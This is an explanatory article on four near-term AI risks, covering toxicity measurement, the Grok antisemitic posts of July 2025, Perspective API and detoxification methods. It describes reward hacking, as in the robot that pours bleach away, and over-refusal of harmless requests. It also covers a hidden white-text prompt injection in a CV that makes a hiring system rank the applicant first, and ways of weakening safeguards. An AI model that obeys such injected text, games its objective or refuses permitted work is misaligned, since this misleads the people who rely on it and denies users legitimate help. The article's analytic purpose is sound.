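# Toxicity, bias, goal misspecification and adversarial examples as near-term risks from AI models

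## The four risks and how to tell them apart

Toxic output, biased predictions, goal misspecification and adversarial examples are near-term risks from artificial intelligence (AI) models, meaning risks that systems in use today already pose. A chatbot that insults its user produces toxic output. A scoring system makes biased predictions if it gives one group of people worse results than another for no good reason. A goal is misspecified when a system does well on the target its developers set but badly on what they hoped to get. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. "Risk" has its usual technical sense here, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm.

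### How models learn

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or generated content. Most present-day models learn from data. Developers supply examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights. Each adjustment slightly improves the training objective, a measure of success that a computer can calculate, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text. Developers choose an objective partly because they can calculate it, which is one reason it may differ from what they want.

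A classifier, such as a spam filter or a toxicity detector, is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Some classifiers return a probability, while others, like the one in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), return only a label, toxic or not. Classifiers come up below both because people worry about their mistakes and because people use them to measure the mistakes of other models.

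Reinforcement learning trains a model by making outputs that earn a high reward more likely and those that earn a penalty less likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. No such score exists for a polite or helpful answer, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several outputs and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a number, then train the original model further using that number as the reward. RLHF is a common way to make a chatbot less abusive, but it can also introduce new faults because the reward model only estimates what people want.

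### Where to look for the fault

The four risks differ in what an investigator has to examine: one output for toxicity, a pattern over many outputs for bias, the objective for goal misspecification, and the response to a deliberately chosen input for adversarial examples.

A toxic output is generated content that is abusive, demeaning or threatening. A single output, read in context, is enough to establish toxicity. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of damage an instance harm and gives a slur as an example. It shows why context matters with the lines "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed", which are harmless together, although the second alone reads as a threat.

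A widely used working definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free tool that helps moderators of online comments. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the tool returns the probability that a comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers now use nearly the same wording to prompt language models to label text, as in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). This definition covers more than abuse, since a comment can be unreasonable without demeaning anyone. The definition in MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* is broader still and includes unsafe advice.

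Bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how a model treats or represents groups of people. Detecting it requires looking at many outputs. Rauh and colleagues point out that "He was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the prompt leaves gender open may cause what they call distributional harm. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on the dialogue model Sparrow, gives a similar example in which a rule can stop the model from writing that women make bad scientists, but the model may still hardly mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier findings that reducing toxicity can worsen such group-level harms, which is a reason to measure toxicity and bias separately.

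Goal misspecification is a gap between the objective that developers train or tell a model to pursue and what they want from it. It often arises because the objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their actual goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that uses up supplies in proportion to how much it cleans. Its designer therefore rewards it for using supplies, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

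The bleach-pouring robot scores well, so an investigator has to compare its objective with what its designers intended. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If more data would fix the problem, then the objective was probably sound. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list goal misgeneralisation separately, since there a model learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations.

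An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model err, though it would not mislead a person. The fault is in how the model responds to that input, and ordinary testing can miss it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) distinguishes cases where a system misbehaves with no adversary present from cases where attackers construct inputs to get the results they want.

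Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use a message sent over a noisy line to explain why the contrast between accidental failures and deliberate attacks matters. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental garbling. An intruder can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting tampering requires a code based on a secret key. Testing a model on randomly drawn inputs has a similar limitation, because it estimates how often the model fails when nobody is searching for failures. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) instead uses adversarial examples to measure worst-case behaviour, where a single successful input is enough to show that the model can be made to fail.

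A little notation makes the differences exact. Write $f(x)$ for the output of a model $f$ on an input $x$. Toxicity is a property of one $f(x)$, given its context. Bias involves a difference between two averages,

$$\Delta = \operatorname{avg}_{x \in A}\, m(f(x)) \;-\; \operatorname{avg}_{x \in B}\, m(f(x)),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are sets of inputs about two groups of people and $m$ is some measure, such as 1 if the model recommends an applicant and 0 if it does not. Whether the difference is unjustified is a further question that the arithmetic cannot settle. Misspecification is a relation between two scoring rules, the proxy $P$ and the intended value $V$: a model that scores very highly on $P$ does poorly on $V$. An adversarial example is a particular input $x'$ on which the model errs, although a person would treat it just like some ordinary $x$ that the model handles correctly.

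### An invented example: the hiring assistant

The following case is invented. A company uses an AI system to read CVs, rank applicants and write to the people it turns down.

One candidate receives a rejection letter that calls her career an embarrassment. The letter is a toxic output, and a reader can tell that from the letter alone. Someone should still read the company's other letters to find out how often this happens.

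Some weeks later, a personnel officer reviews the system's decisions on 400 applicants whom a panel of experts rated equally qualified. The system shortlisted 30% of the 200 applicants under forty (60 people) but only 15% of the 200 older ones (30 people). Every rejection letter is courteous, and the company could think of a reason for rejecting any single applicant, so the bias is visible only when the two rates are compared. The comparison also relies on the experts' rating, because without it the gap might have an innocent explanation.

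The officer then learns that the developers trained the ranking to minimise time-to-hire, the number of days between advertising a post and filling it. The company wanted good staff who stay, and quick hiring seemed a fair proxy. The system now favours applicants who answer e-mails fastest, and it does very well on time-to-hire. More data would only make it better at spotting quick repliers. Someone could study its rankings for a long time without noticing the problem, but would find it in minutes by comparing the specification with the company's reasons for hiring.

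An applicant has added a line to his CV in white text on a white background, an instruction to rank him first. A human reader can't see the line, but the system processes it with the rest of the CV and puts him at the top. To confirm that the line caused this, an engineer submits the CV with and without it and compares the ranks. Testing the system on ten thousand honest CVs would not have revealed the weakness.

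| Risk | What to examine | Standard of judgement | Usual metric | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | One output in its context | Is it abusive, demeaning or threatening? | A classifier's toxicity score; share of outputs above a cut-off | Cleaner training data, RLHF, output filters |
| Biased prediction | A pattern over many outputs | Do groups fare differently without justification? | Gap between groups in selection rate, error rate or tone | Audits, retraining on curated data, human review |
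| Goal misspecification | The objective | Would full success on the objective give the designers what they want? | No standard one; proxy score set against a fuller, costlier evaluation | Several objectives at once, rewards learned from human judgements, oversight |
| Adversarial example | The response to a deliberately chosen input | Does the model err where the input would not mislead a person? | Share of attacks that succeed | Training on adversarial examples, input checks |

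The metrics for toxicity and bias work differently. Rauh and colleagues observe that it makes sense to reduce the total for an instance harm, while a distributional harm usually calls for a comparison between groups. Only four of the 17 benchmarks they mapped covered instance harms. The table has no metric for misspecification. To supply one, developers would have to measure what the proxy stands in for, and they often chose a proxy because that was hard to measure.

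Each risk has its usual remedies, but none is guaranteed to work. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures against toxicity by stage, from processing the data before training to post-processing the finished text. For bias, *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) repeats an earlier survey's list of regular audits, retraining with curated data, fairness metrics, and human experts involved in development and monitoring. For goal misspecification, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, since a trick that exploits one proxy may fail against another, but they warn that some bad behaviour could satisfy all of them. The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds attack inputs to the training data. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists it alongside methods for detecting attacks.

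### Harms and causes

A harm is the damage done to people, and its cause is the technical fault or outside act that led to it. Terms vary between papers. *Not My Voice!* (2024) distinguishes a harm from a hazard, which is a source or situation with potential for harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses "source of risk" for a causal or contributing factor.

Toxic output and biased prediction are harms, while goal misspecification and adversarial examples are causes, so a full account of an incident will often need both a harm and a cause. The insulting letter at the invented company could have come from abusive text in the training data, a reward for bluntness, or a hidden line in the candidate's own CV. Amodei and colleagues mention another possible cause, in which a language model is given inputs unlike its training data and outputs offensive text with high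 confidence that nothing is wrong. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the cause is an adversarial example $X$ and the harm is toxic output, which occurs if a toxicity detector flags the text that the model generates from $X$.

A cause can also exist without any harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found that most of the recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and did no real-world damage.

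Hoffmann's classification also shows that the division is not always clear. She lists biased output under "AI failures", one of six mechanisms through which harm comes about, and so treats it as a cause. That suits decisions about jobs or loans, where a skewed ranking leads to an inequitable distribution of resources or opportunities, which Rauh and colleagues call an allocational harm. It suits what they call representational harm less well, because when a text refers to people in a stereotyped or denigrating way because of who they are, the output itself does the damage. Calling bias a harm is therefore a simplification, but it seems a reasonable one because it keeps attention on the people whom the model treats unequally, whatever the underlying engineering fault.

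Larger catalogues have the same problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticizes the AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published risks, for listing causal factors such as system failures among its domains of risk. It proposes separate taxonomies for harms and their sources. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines real incidents and links each harm to the issue that led to it.

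### Where the four items come from

Of the four risk categories, goal misspecification draws most on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Lin and colleagues count among the foundational works of contemporary AI safety. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems, and sorted them by the point at which things went wrong.

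- The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path, and a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes.
- The designer may know the right objective, or have a way to check it, but find it too costly to evaluate often. The cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and it cannot ask the office staff about every object.
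- The objective may be sound and the learning bad, because of poor data or a model too simple for the task. The robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet, or it takes habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous.

Goal misspecification means giving a system the wrong objective. It often happens because designers can't check the intended objective often enough, so they settle for a signal that is easier to measure, such as visible dirt for a cleaning robot.

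The other risks fall mostly outside this scheme. Amodei and colleagues named fairness and security as related problems, separate from accidents, and discussed adversarial inputs mainly as a way to fool a learned reward function. The study of toxicity and bias came from research on language technology and on fairness in machine learning. These research communities remain partly separate, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still lists discrimination and toxicity in one table of risks, and misspecification and adversarial attacks in another.

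No founding text seems to group exactly these four risks. The closest published list may be DecodingTrust, which assesses the trustworthiness of GPT models. According to Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, DecodingTrust covers eight areas, including toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness and adversarial robustness, but not goal misspecification.

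## Toxic output: definition, measurement and remedies

### What counts as toxic

People object to plenty of model output that isn't abusive, demeaning or threatening, and a remedy for toxicity often does little about it.

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. "You are a worthless idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack a protected characteristic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found studies that used a general toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the mismatch. Hate speech can also be calm and free of rude words, as in a paragraph arguing that some ethnic group isn't intelligent enough to vote. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, use the term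 "implicit toxicity" for veiled forms such as sarcasm and condescension, and note that these are harder to label and detect than slurs or open insults.

Profanity is the opposite case, since it can be rude without abusing anyone ("that was a bloody brilliant match"). Automatic detectors often confuse profanity with abuse. Detoxify, a free classifier used in several studies below, scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to a warning in its documentation quoted by Hartmann and colleagues.

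Harmful information can be delivered politely, so a toxicity classifier would pass a courteous answer on how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Filtering the training data also works differently for harmful information than for toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers removed text about biological threats from the training data. The models lacked the knowledge, and attackers found it hard to restore by further training. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text did not protect models as consistently, probably because pathogen work depends on specific facts, whereas anyone who knows ordinary English can put together an insult.

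Whether an output is toxic often depends on context. Suppose a woman receives a threatening letter in a language she can't read and pastes it into an AI translator. A faithful translation contains the threat, and she needs to see it, perhaps to show the police. If a customer-service chatbot wrote the same sentence to her unprompted, it would be toxic output. The translator fails if it softens the letter or adds menace that the original lacked. Dan and colleagues report that real translation systems make both kinds of error. Context also matters when people quote a slur to condemn it or use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

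### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it produced a series of antisemitic posts. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the chatbot used that name, singled out an account for the surname "Steinberg", and explained this with stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best "deal with this problem", it answered Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts provoked it further, much as Twitter users had provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

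It was easy to see without statistics that these posts were toxic, but harder to explain why Grok wrote them. xAI apologised four days later. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports the company's explanation that an update had been feeding Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. According to the technical part of xAI's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and match earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

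NPR had pointed to another instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added it the weekend before and removed it on the Tuesday. NPR and xAI blamed different wording, but both blamed instructions. xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

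That seems only partly right. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the stereotypes had to come from the thread or from the model's training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it. The instructions triggered behaviour the model was already capable of. Anyone who had tested the model without its instructions or a hostile thread could easily have missed the danger.

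### Measuring toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts

The standard way to measure toxicity dates from 2020, when Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, asked how often language models turn abusive without any attempt to provoke them. Their models only continued a text and had no chat training. The procedure has outlived them:

1. Collect prompts. The team took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half served as the prompt.
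2. Let the model continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picks words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
3. Score every continuation with a classifier, here Perspective API, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
4. Summarise the scores in two figures.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ for the number of prompts. The first figure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages over prompts. The second, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more:

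$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5 \,\}.$$

On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same (0.52 and 0.50). Toxic prompts raised GPT-2's toxicity probability to 0.88. Models tend to continue in the tone of the prompt, which is also what went wrong in Grok's threads.

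A probability of 0.48 doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of crossing the line, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{25} = 1 - 0.97^{25} \approx 0.53.$$

With three continuations instead of 25, the same model would score about 9%, so figures from studies with different numbers of continuations can't be compared directly. The score also depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If half the prompts were safe and the other half had a 6% chance of toxicity per continuation, the average would still be 3%, but the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 would fall to 39%.

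The classifier's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of its sentences, the model's measured toxicity probability would be 22%. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 documents written by people, but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

It still makes sense to look at the worst of many outputs, because a product with millions of users draws far more than 25 samples a day. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

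### The case against Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. It was free, fast and easy to use, and researchers adopted it for purposes well beyond comment moderation. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29.

Hartmann and colleagues first object that Jigsaw's definition ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, when abuse often keeps them there. They cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. The same remark may repel one reader and attract another, so it is odd to treat the effect as a property of the text. The definition also requires both rudeness and a likely departure, but the people who labelled the training data needed only one of the two, so the classifier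 learned a looser definition than the published one.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw calibrated them on a set in which half the comments were toxic. In that set, comments scoring 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. If only 3% of the comments in a corpus are toxic, and scores are distributed as before among toxic and among harmless comments, the ratio becomes $9 \times 3$ to $1 \times 97$, so only about 22% of comments with that score are toxic. At a score of 0.5, the usual cut-off, only 3% are.

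The tool scores a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Its results are also uneven across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change or letting users stay on an old version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version of the tool. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a large benchmark suite. A researcher who compared a new model's fresh scores with an old model's published ones could have reported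 progress that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

Some of this criticism reflects Jigsaw's openness. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the company's failures are unusually well documented because it published its own bias tests, and that nobody can inspect closed competitors in the same way. In realistic tests of hate speech detection, Perspective performed badly but beat academic models. The hardest complaint to answer is that a field let one company's changing product define what it was measuring.

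Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to rescore old texts or check published figures. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record for historical comparison.

No single tool is replacing Perspective. Many researchers have moved to Detoxify, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. However, it was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages where Perspective covered eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen categories, but the model behind it can change without notice, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that take a written policy along with the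 text, so a user can specify, for example, that a translator may repeat insults. The definition of toxicity then depends on whoever writes the policy, and researchers need to publish the wording so that others can repeat the test. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with a fixed version and scores that have been checked against human judgements.

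Newer test sets cover more languages. Dan and colleagues list PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages and uses labels from native speakers.

### Remedies, from training data to finished text

Developers can act on toxicity before training, during training, while the model is generating text, or afterwards. Results from different papers are hard to compare, for the reasons above. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on RealToxicityPrompts and scored all the responses with Detoxify, so their figures are a useful starting point. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and a rise usually means the method has damaged the model's command of language.

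| Method | Where it acts | Toxicity score, Qwen3-8B | Toxicity score, Llama 3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3 / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.452 | 0.427 | 10.60 / 9.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training | 0.415 | 0.368 | 10.73 / 10.88 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Training | 0.392 | 0.275 | 11.28 / 10.71 |
| GLOSS (their own method) | Direct edit of the weights | 0.253 | 0.245 | 11.38 / 11.16 |
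| Self-Reminder | Instruction in the prompt | 0.343 | 0.359 | 10.62 / 9.72 |
| SafeDecoding | Choice of each next token | 0.339 | 0.322 | 14.95 / 13.52 |
| Self-Examination | Finished text | 0.243 | 0.248 | 10.62 / 9.71 |

Both models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. A finished chatbot would start from much lower scores.

#### Filtering the training data

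The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a word from a blocklist, but a better one uses a classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a version that replaces any training example scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.5.

Deleting a toxic document also removes everything else in it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (*Detoxification for LLM*, 2026) therefore rewrite toxic passages while keeping their meaning. A language model rewrites the text alongside a smaller model trained on hateful text. When the smaller model gives a word a much higher probability than the main model does, the system makes that word less likely. It produces several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

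When Shao and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on the rewritten text, its toxicity probability over 25 continuations fell from 0.54 to 0.18. For Llama 2 7B it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. The rewritten data covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, yet toxicity also fell on a test that included abuse of disabled people (from 0.40 to 0.19 for GPT2-XL). The output became less fluent (perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5) and less varied (the share of distinct words fell from 0.26 to 0.16). These models had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer cleaned the whole corpus from the start.

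Perhaps developers shouldn't clean it completely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model which has seen some toxic text is easier to detoxify later. Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Inside the network, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other,

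$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value near 1 means that nobody can push the model away from concept $i$ without also disturbing something else. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it brought the overlap down.

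Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity could tell toxic from harmless text more accurately in the version with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. Without intervention, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 internal components away from the toxic direction during text generation. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than those trained on none. The benefit reversed at high shares, and the researchers call 25% exaggerated and do not recommend it.

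The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and two extreme sources of text, which is too little to support Li and colleagues' claim that it definitively answers whether to filter. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering, and a person who downloads such a model and skips that step gets the more toxic version. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that the cleanest data must give the cleanest chatbot, and it is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, which reports that toxicity filtering gives weak protection.

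#### Fine-tuning and RLHF

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons between answers to train a reward model, which then scores the model's answers during training. The model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no reward model. Given a preferred and a rejected answer to one prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

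In Duan and colleagues' test, supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's score by 14% and DPO cut it by 36%. On Qwen3-8B, DPO cut the score by only 13%. These training runs used about 2,000 pairs, and commercial developers use far more data. But DPO may also have a more basic limit. Both Duan and Li cite a 2024 study which concluded that DPO teaches a model to bypass the internal machinery that produces toxic text, without removing it.

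Removing the machinery turns out to be difficult. Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 internal vectors most associated with toxicity, and the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining vectors could combine to produce the same words. Their method, GLOSS, therefore looks for a whole set of directions that separates toxic from harmless sentences across all layers of the network. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, GLOSS replaces each relevant weight matrix $W$ by

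$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}\Big) W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The multiplication removes whatever part of the layer's output points in a toxic direction and leaves the rest alone. This took Qwen3-8B from 0.452 to 0.253. As a check, the team removed the same number of random directions, and the score stayed at 0.462. One doubt remains about what counts as toxic here. GLOSS ranks directions by how many words from a list of bad words they bring up, so it may work better on swearing than on polite contempt. The authors say that another toxicity signal could replace the list.

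#### Steering during generation

A developer can also intervene while the model writes, without changing its weights. The simplest way is to add an instruction to be respectful. Self-Reminder, listed in the table, does roughly this, and it is the reverse of what happened to Grok. Other methods change how the model chooses each word. In reward-augmented decoding, a small model scores the most likely next tokens for toxicity, and the system shifts probability towards the harmless ones.

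*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested detoxification methods on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 especially provocative prompts and three continuations for each. Without treatment, 63.9% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Reward-augmented decoding at its strongest setting cut this to 4.6% but raised perplexity from 4.13 to 7.21. The paper's own method, TIDE, cut it to 0.3% with a perplexity of 5.53.

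TIDE works on the prompt. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and TIDE changes those numbers slightly. It tries a handful of random changes, lets the model write a continuation for each, has a classifier score the results, and estimates from the scores which way to move. In symbols, if $X$ stands for the numbers and $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the resulting text, it computes

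$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

from $n$ random changes $U_i$ of size $\mu$, takes a small step against $g$, and repeats until the score drops below 0.5. The changes are so slight that the numbers still translate back into exactly the same prompt.

The 0.3% figure mainly shows that TIDE's search nearly always succeeded, because TIDE searched for continuations that Perspective would score below 0.5, and the test then counted how many Perspective scored above 0.5. A supplementary test that used Detoxify to score toxicity is better evidence, and TIDE still produced less toxic text than competing methods at similar perplexity. But TIDE is slow, taking up to nine seconds per response, compared with about one for reward-augmented decoding.

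#### Filtering the output

A system can intervene one last time after the text is complete. A filter scores the text, and the system then blocks it, replaces it with a refusal or generates another. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced this kind of measure, posting that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". In Duan and colleagues' comparison, the method closest to an output filter is Self-Examination, in which a language model checks a response for harm. It reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.243, slightly better than GLOSS. Perplexity hardly changed, as expected when the model itself stays the same.

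A filter can block most toxic output, but many of the texts it blocks may be harmless. Suppose a model writes something toxic 3% of the time, and a filter catches 90% of toxic texts but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 30 are toxic. The filter stops 27 of them and lets three through, so the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 outputs falls from 53% to about 7%. But it also blocks 19 of the 970 harmless texts, which make up roughly four in ten of the texts it blocks. With the same filter, that share rises as toxic output becomes rarer.

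### The costs of detoxification

Toxicity classifiers wrongly block some kinds of text more than others because they rely heavily on surface features such as swearwords, group names and dialect. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues cite later work showing that it over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs but misses much indirectly worded hatred of minorities.

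When such a classifier is used to filter training data, it removes text by and about minorities more often than other text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues warned that detoxified models become worse at handling the language of these groups. Welbl and colleagues raised the same concern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The people most harmed by abuse may therefore get a model that understands them less well. An ordinary evaluation can easily miss this problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that if Perspective is used both to filter the data and to score the model, the score can't show what the filter wrongly removed.

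Filtering toxic text from the training data can also remove useful skills. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which it made models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. A filtered model could therefore be less useful to a moderator who needs it to find abuse.

The drawback that users notice most is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model might refuse when a teacher asks for examples of Nazi propaganda to discuss in class, or when the woman with the threatening letter asks for a translation. The measures described above don't penalize this. A model that answered every prompt with a stock apology would have almost no toxicity and could have excellent perplexity, because such apologies are fluent. Researchers therefore have to test for over-refusal separately. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) does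 so with 250 safe prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Developers have responded at several stages. Dan and colleagues describe filters designed to spare dialect and minority speech. Shao and colleagues rewrite passages that a filter would delete, which at least keeps their content. Classifiers given a written policy can make exceptions for quotation or translation. OpenAI had trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. With GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved to "safe completions", an approach based on the safety of the answer, so that the model can help with the acceptable part of a request.

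Models produce unprovoked abuse much less often than they did in 2020. Saglam and Kalogerias concentrated on the hardest RealToxicityPrompts prompts because the models they tested showed little toxicity on the rest, even without safety training. Part of the change may come from the measurement, since they drew three continuations where Gehman and colleagues drew 25, sampled words much less randomly, and used a retrained version of Perspective. Safety training reduces open abuse further, but less evenly than English-language tests suggest. Dan and colleagues report that preference data come mostly from a few widely used languages, and that malicious prompts in other languages are more likely to get unsafe answers. Mixing languages within a prompt also helps attackers, as do long conversations. Safeguards can also be weakened after release. In one study Dan and colleagues cite, fine-tuning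 a model on a small set of toxic examples in a single language weakened its safeguards in others.

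## Biased predictions: competing definitions and remedies

### Statistical bias and unfair bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it errs in one direction on average. A model that overestimates everyone's salary by £1,000 is biased in this sense, though it treats men and women alike. A model can also be unfair without making this kind of error. If a company has underpaid women for years, a model could predict its salaries perfectly and still be an unfair tool for making new offers.

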